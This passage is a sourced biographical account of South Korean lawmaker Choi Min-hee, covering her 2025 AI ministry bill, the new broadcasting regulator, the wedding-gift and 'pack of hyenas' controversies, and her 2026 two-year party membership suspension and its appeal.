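Choi proposed a bill on AI policy on 16 April 2025, twelve days after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. With a presidential election coming, parties were already considering how to reorganise the government. Her bill would have renamed the science ministry the "Ministry of Science, Technology, Information, Communications, and Artificial Intelligence" and made its minister a deputy prime minister responsible for coordinating AI and science policy across government. It would also have moved the ministry's broadcasting duties to the KCC and created a separate agency for the postal service.

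Choi Min-hee's bill would have put all broadcasting policy under one regulator. She argued that broadcasting policy is fundamentally different in nature from AI and science policy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chairperson Choi Min-hee of the Science and Technology Committee Proposes Bill*. Choi Su-jin had made much the same argument about the committee eight months earlier. Choi Min-hee's bill applied it to ministries but left the committee unchanged.

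In the same statement she said the new ministry should concentrate on promoting the AI and science industries. She did not mention risks from AI or what the state should do about them. This is little evidence for judging her views on AI. The safety duties in the AI Basic Act do not add to it, because a unanimous vote on a merger of 19 bills is little guide to any one member's views. By contrast, she had a four-decade record of positions on broadcasting.

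### The commission that replaced the KCC

The Democrats won the presidency in June 2025, and that October the Broadcasting, Media and Communications Commission replaced the KCC. It has seven members instead of five. The president picks two, his party recommends two and the opposition recommends three, which gives the government side four votes to three once all the seats are full. The reform thus kept the built-in majority for the president's side that both parties had fought over.

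Filling the seats took months. By early 2026 the new commission had only two members, chair Kim Jong-cheol and lawyer Ryu Shin-hwan, both appointed by the president. The Democrats had named two professors, Ko Min-su and Yoon Seong-ok, but the People Power Party had not put forward its candidate for a full-time seat. The Assembly customarily votes on both sides' candidates together, so the Democrats' nominees had to wait. Choi wrote on social media that the Speaker should put them to a vote first, according to DigitalToday.

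This nearly reversed the Democrats' position in 2023, when the disputed seat was Choi's own. They had argued then that a president must not run the regulator without the members the opposition was entitled to choose. If the Speaker had agreed to her request, the commission would have had four members, a majority of its seats, all from the government side. Choi could fairly answer that the cases differed. In 2023 the opposition had a candidate and Yoon would not appoint her. In 2026 the opposition was holding up the vote by naming nobody, which in effect gave it a veto that no law provides.

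Her answer was less convincing after 26 February, when the Assembly voted down Cheon Young-sik, the People Power Party's nominee for the full-time seat. Critics inside and outside parliament objected that Pen & Mike, the news outlet he led, had published a column defending Yoon's martial law, according to DigitalToday. There is a serious case against letting someone with that record regulate broadcasters, but a majority had now rejected an opposition candidate over politics, as the People Power Party had wanted Yoon to do with Choi.

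The Speaker later approved another of the party's candidates, Choi Soo-young, for a part-time seat. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that the commission held its first plenary meeting on 10 April 2026, about six months after its launch, and took up overdue licence renewals for television companies. It also began work on implementing the laws on broadcasters' boards, which the Assembly had passed again in 2025 under a president who would sign them. The Democrats' commission was more restrained on this point than Yoon's two-member KCC, which had chosen directors on its first day. In August the new commission still had six of its seven members. Choi Da-hyun (최다현, 2026) wrote in *방미통위의 빈 의자* that it had no nameplate at its entrance because the unveiling ceremony was on hold until the last member joined.

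### The end of her chairmanship

Committee chairs serve for half of the Assembly's four-year term. Choi kept the post despite complaints about her treatment of reporters. Her term ended when the second half began, on 30 May 2026 according to Byun Se-hyun (변세현, 2026) in *국힘 몫 6개 상임위장 선출… 55일 만에 ‘원 구성’*. The parties had not yet agreed on new chairs, mainly because both wanted to chair the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews other committees' bills before they reach the floor.

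Kim Seung-hyun (김승현, 2026) reported in *국회, 與 주도로 법사위 서영교 등 11명 상임위원장 선출...국민의힘 불참* that on 30 June the Democrats again elected 11 committee chairs by themselves while the People Power Party stayed away. Song Ki-heon, a fellow Democrat, took over from Choi. At the meeting he chaired on 8 September, members argued about whether Lee Jin-sook should speak or vote on matters from her time at the KCC, and the People Power Party walked out before the vote.

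## Disputes with journalists, party office and suspension, 2025–2026

The two main complaints about Choi's conduct as chair date from October 2025, and both involved people who had to answer to her committee. Every autumn the Assembly's committees audit the ministries and public bodies they oversee, and a chair has more power over those bodies during the audit than at any other time.

On 20 October Choi ordered the head of MBC's news division to leave an audit session. Four days later the People Power Party's media committee complained to the police that she had violated the Broadcasting Act and abused her authority. Its spokesperson, Sohn Sujo, said Choi had thrown him out simply because of a report unfavourable to her, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accused of Violating the Broadcasting Act and Abusing Authority*.

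That account of her motive comes from an opponent. A chair has to keep order, and the Assembly may fairly ask a public broadcaster how it makes its news. But if Sohn was right, Choi used public office to punish an editor for his coverage, the kind of act her own movement had spent the 1980s fighting. Jung Chung-rae, who then led Choi's party, the Democrats, also raised concerns about the removal. On 31 October the party's chief spokesperson said the leadership would review the whole audit, including the controversy over Choi, but that the review did not assume she would resign as chair, The Asia Business Daily reported.

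### Wedding money from audited bodies

Choi's daughter married at the National Assembly on 18 October, during the audit. Guests at South Korean weddings usually give money, and the online invitation had a feature for paying by card. Wreaths from organisations under the committee's oversight lined the venue, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Minhee's Daughter Held Wedding at National Assembly Last Weekend*. Financial News (2025) reported that officials from audited agencies and companies gave money.

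Choi said she had been unable to pay attention to family matters and would be more careful. When Park Junghoon of the People Power Party brought up the money in committee on 21 October, she replied that she had not sent invitations to companies or audited bodies. She said in The Asia Business Daily's *I Couldn't Be Involved Much in My Daughter's Wedding* that people knew about the wedding only because a YouTube channel had publicised it.

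A press camera then caught her in the plenary chamber checking how much officials and politicians had given. Her office said on 26 October that the messages on her screen told aides to return the money from institutions and companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Minhee Says Wedding Gift List Message Was for Returning Congratulatory Money*. This plausibly explains why she had the list, since returning gifts requires knowing who sent them, but it also confirmed that bodies under audit had given money.

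Song Eon-seok of the People Power Party called on Choi to resign as chair. He argued that the repayments were hard to verify and that returning a bribe does not undo the crime, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Song Eon-seok Urges Choi Minhee to Resign as Committee Chair*. It was for investigators to determine whether the gifts were bribes, but her office's explanation conceded his other charge, that she had made her aides do a private job.

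A civic group filed a criminal complaint, and police summoned its representative that November, Financial News reported in *Police Summon Civic Group Over 'Choi Min Hee Daughter's Wedding Gift' Accusation* (2025). On 23 January 2026 officers spent about two hours searching the Assembly office that manages the wedding venue, The Asia Business Daily reported. By then there was also an allegation that someone had booked the hall on the family's behalf. Choi welcomed the search and said that the booking and use of the hall had been lawful throughout and that she had enjoyed no privileges, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Minhee Responds to 'Daughter's Wedding Hall Allegations'*.

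In February 2026 the Democratic Party's ethics panel gave Choi a warning over the wedding money. This was the lightest penalty available, but it counted against her nine months later.

### On the Supreme Council, on the losing side

At the party convention of 17 August 2026, Choi backed Jung for the leadership against Kim Min-seok, who won. Choi put Jung's support at 46 percent. She won a seat on the Supreme Council, and her ally Lee Sung-yoon describes her as its senior member, elected directly by the party's members. If the party followed its custom of giving that title to the candidate with the most votes, Choi finished first in the council election even though she had backed the losing candidate for leader.

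The contest left a lasting grievance. During the race, Kim accused Jung's supporters of secretly allying with the religious group Shincheonji. In early November he apologised and acknowledged that he had no evidence, according to Bahk.

Jung's supporters wanted more than an apology. A party task force had released membership figures in connection with the Shincheonji allegation, including 3,304 people who had been entitled to vote at the convention. At the end of November, Choi asked the party to publish when those voters had joined. She argued that Jung's name would be clear if there was no evidence that they had joined to influence the convention. The request was reasonable because the party holds the dates, but a cluster of new members before the vote would not by itself prove who had recruited them.

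### The impeachment remark

On 16 October 2026 Choi told a closed meeting of party members in Namyangju, the city she represents, that Lee Jae-myung, as party leader, had opposed impeaching Yoon. After the remark later became public, she admitted she was mistaken and said Lee had consistently supported impeachment since Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, according to The Korea Herald's *DP lawmaker handed 2-yr suspension of party membership over remarks on Lee* (2026).

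This was a serious error for a Democrat, and Choi had been in the Assembly when it impeached Yoon. The timing was also bad for her faction. Kim had already accused Jung's camp of working with Lee's opponents when Choi, one of the camp's most senior figures, told members something false that damaged the president.

### "A pack of hyenas"

In a group chat with supporters in early November, Choi shared a picture of photographers and video journalists covering a general meeting of Democratic lawmakers. She called the journalists "a pack of hyenas" and wrote that they would do anything for footage that sowed discord. The message leaked on 11 November, and she apologised at a press conference the same day.

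Lee Jong-bae, a former Seoul city councillor from the People Power Party, filed a defamation complaint with the police on 12 November. He said Choi's words exposed the double standard of someone who talks about democracy but scorns journalists when they cause discomfort, according to The Korea Times' *Ruling party lawmaker accused of defamation for calling journalists 'pack of hyenas'* (2026).

The Korea Press Photographers' Association called the message an explicit insult and said it could have a chilling effect on press freedom. It also planned to press charges, according to Son (2026) in *Lawmaker's leaked 'pack of hyenas' description of journalists sparks controversy*. The association had better standing to complain than Lee Jong-bae, a politician from a rival party, because its members were the people she had described. The photographers also had permission to be in the building and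 were doing their ordinary work.

As a press monitor, Choi had criticised what journalists published, but here she objected to journalists recording a real quarrel within her party. A private message to supporters does less harm than removing an editor from an official session, but this one was harder to dismiss as a slip because it came a year after the MBC incident.

### From inspection to suspension

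Kim ordered the party's inspection unit to examine Choi's words and conduct the day after her apology.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 November | A party member petitions the ethics panel to discipline Kim over the Shincheonji claim |
| 12 November | Kim orders an inspection of Choi |
| 15 November | Kim receives the findings and refers her to the ethics panel |
| 20 November | The panel announces a hearing for 27 November |
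| 23 November | Choi receives the panel's request for an explanation, by her account |
| 27 November | The panel votes to suspend her, and sends the petition against Kim to a full meeting |
| 1 December | Choi says she has received the written decision |

The panel's head, Lee Chang-hwan, said that some of her remarks had damaged the party's dignity and that the panel had weighed all the circumstances before deciding on severe discipline. The rules did not allow him to name the penalty, but several sources told reporters that it was a two-year suspension of her party membership.

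The party's four penalties are a warning, suspension from party office, suspension of membership and expulsion. Membership suspensions run from one month to two years, according to Ra Chang-hyun (라창현, 2026), in *민주당 윤리심판원 "최민희 '당원권 2년 정지'*. Choi's two-year suspension was therefore the longest possible. The inspection had also covered an allegation that she interfered in the election of the party's women's committee chair, but Lee Chang-hwan's public explanation mentioned only her remarks.

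Her earlier warning partly explains the severity of the penalty. Ra reported on the morning of the hearing that party rules require a heavier penalty for anyone who gives new cause for discipline after being penalized. The panel therefore could not just warn her again, but it could have suspended her from party office or suspended her membership for a few months. The reason it gave publicly does not explain why it chose the maximum.

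### What she would lose

If the decision becomes final, Choi would lose her seat on the Supreme Council and could not run for the Democrats in the 2028 general election, according to Park Yu-bin (박유빈, 2026), in *최민희 중징계에 친청계 “김민석은?”*. She also could not stand for party posts during the suspension, and Ra adds that she would face a penalty in later Assembly primaries.

The length of the suspension matters because the election is due in April 2028, about sixteen months after the panel's vote. A two-year suspension covers it, but a one-year suspension would not. With a one-year suspension, Choi would probably still lose the Council seat, and the penalty in primaries could still hurt her, but she would have some chance of a nomination. She called the decision a "political death sentence", which is a fair description of her prospects as a Democrat. However, the party cannot remove her from the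 Assembly, and its rules do not stop her from standing without its nomination.

### Whether the procedure was fair

Choi complained that the panel had rushed the case and denied her a basic chance to defend herself. She told the Supreme Council on 30 November, in remarks that Ra reported, that the request for an explanation contained only keywords and did not say what she had to answer. The request reached her four days before the hearing, which the panel refused to postpone, and the panel chose the member in charge of her case even later than that.

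This probably made little difference for the two remarks, since she knew what she had said, had apologised for one and had corrected the other. A week before the hearing, Cho Jung-hun (조정훈, 2026) reported in *민주당 윤리심판원, 27일 최민희 징계 심의* that it would concern both remarks. The women's committee allegation is different, because nobody can answer a charge of interfering in an election without knowing what the interference was supposed to be. If that allegation affected the length of the suspension, her objection is strong. Short notice also leaves less time to argue about the penalty, the part of the case most open to dispute.

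Choi's allies focused on Kim. Lee Sung-yoon asked why the panel had dealt with Choi first when the petition against Kim was older and, in his view, more serious. Han Min-soo, another Council member in Jung's camp, said people would accept the outcome only if the panel held both to the same standard. Ra reported that Han also cited Choi's part in resisting Yoon's efforts to control broadcasting. That gives the party a reason to be grateful to her, but it has no bearing on whether her remarks broke party rules.

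The comparison with Kim is harder to answer. Both made damaging claims about fellow Democrats that they later had to retract. Kim made his during a leadership contest that he went on to win, when it could have changed votes, while Choi made hers in a closed meeting two months after the convention. But Choi also had a previous warning and the hyenas message against her.

The two cases also reached the panel by different routes. Kim could order an inspection of Choi and refer her himself three days later. The complaint against him came from an ordinary member, and the panel first had to decide whether to consider it. This explains much of the difference in speed, even if the panel was unbiased. The process still favours the party leader, who is unlikely to order an inspection of himself. The panel has not cleared Kim, so the charge that the two were penalised unequally is premature.

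Kim avoided commenting on the suspension. Kwon Mi-kyung, a Council member aligned with him, said the party had to respect decisions made under its rules whether or not it agreed with them.

About 2,000 of Jung's supporters rallied near the Assembly on 28 November and called on Kim to resign. The next day, 152 of the party's 161 lawmakers issued a statement urging an end to the infighting. Choi signed it, but Kim and Jung did not. The pollster Realmeter listed Choi's suspension among the causes of the party's nearly four-point fall in a week. But it polled on 26 and 27 November, and news of the suspension came out only on the evening of the 27th, so most respondents could have been reacting to the quarrel but not the suspension.

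### The review

A member has seven days from notification to ask for reconsideration, and the ethics panel then has sixty days to decide. It reports the result to the Supreme Council, on which both Choi and Kim sit. Counting from 1 December, Choi has until 8 December to apply, so the panel would have to decide by 6 February 2027 at the latest. Edaily reported on 1 December that she found the decision harsh and intended to apply, but Lee Ho-seung (이호승, 2026) wrote the same day in *이동학 "최민희 징계, 재심서 안 바뀔 것* that she had already applied.

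This procedure is weak because the panel reviews its own decision. Lee Dong-hak, a former Supreme Council member, pointed out that a court appeal, unlike this one, goes to new judges. He expected the penalty to stand unless circumstances changed, and dismissed fears that the case was the start of a purge of Jung's supporters from the party's candidate lists. Shin Yul, a political scientist at Myongji University, thought the panel might shorten the suspension but was unlikely to drop it, given her earlier warning.

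Choi has said she will go to court if the review fails. On 4 December Jung again called the penalty unjust and excessive, and his allies on the Council told a party leadership meeting that the procedure was flawed, according to Park Yu-bin.
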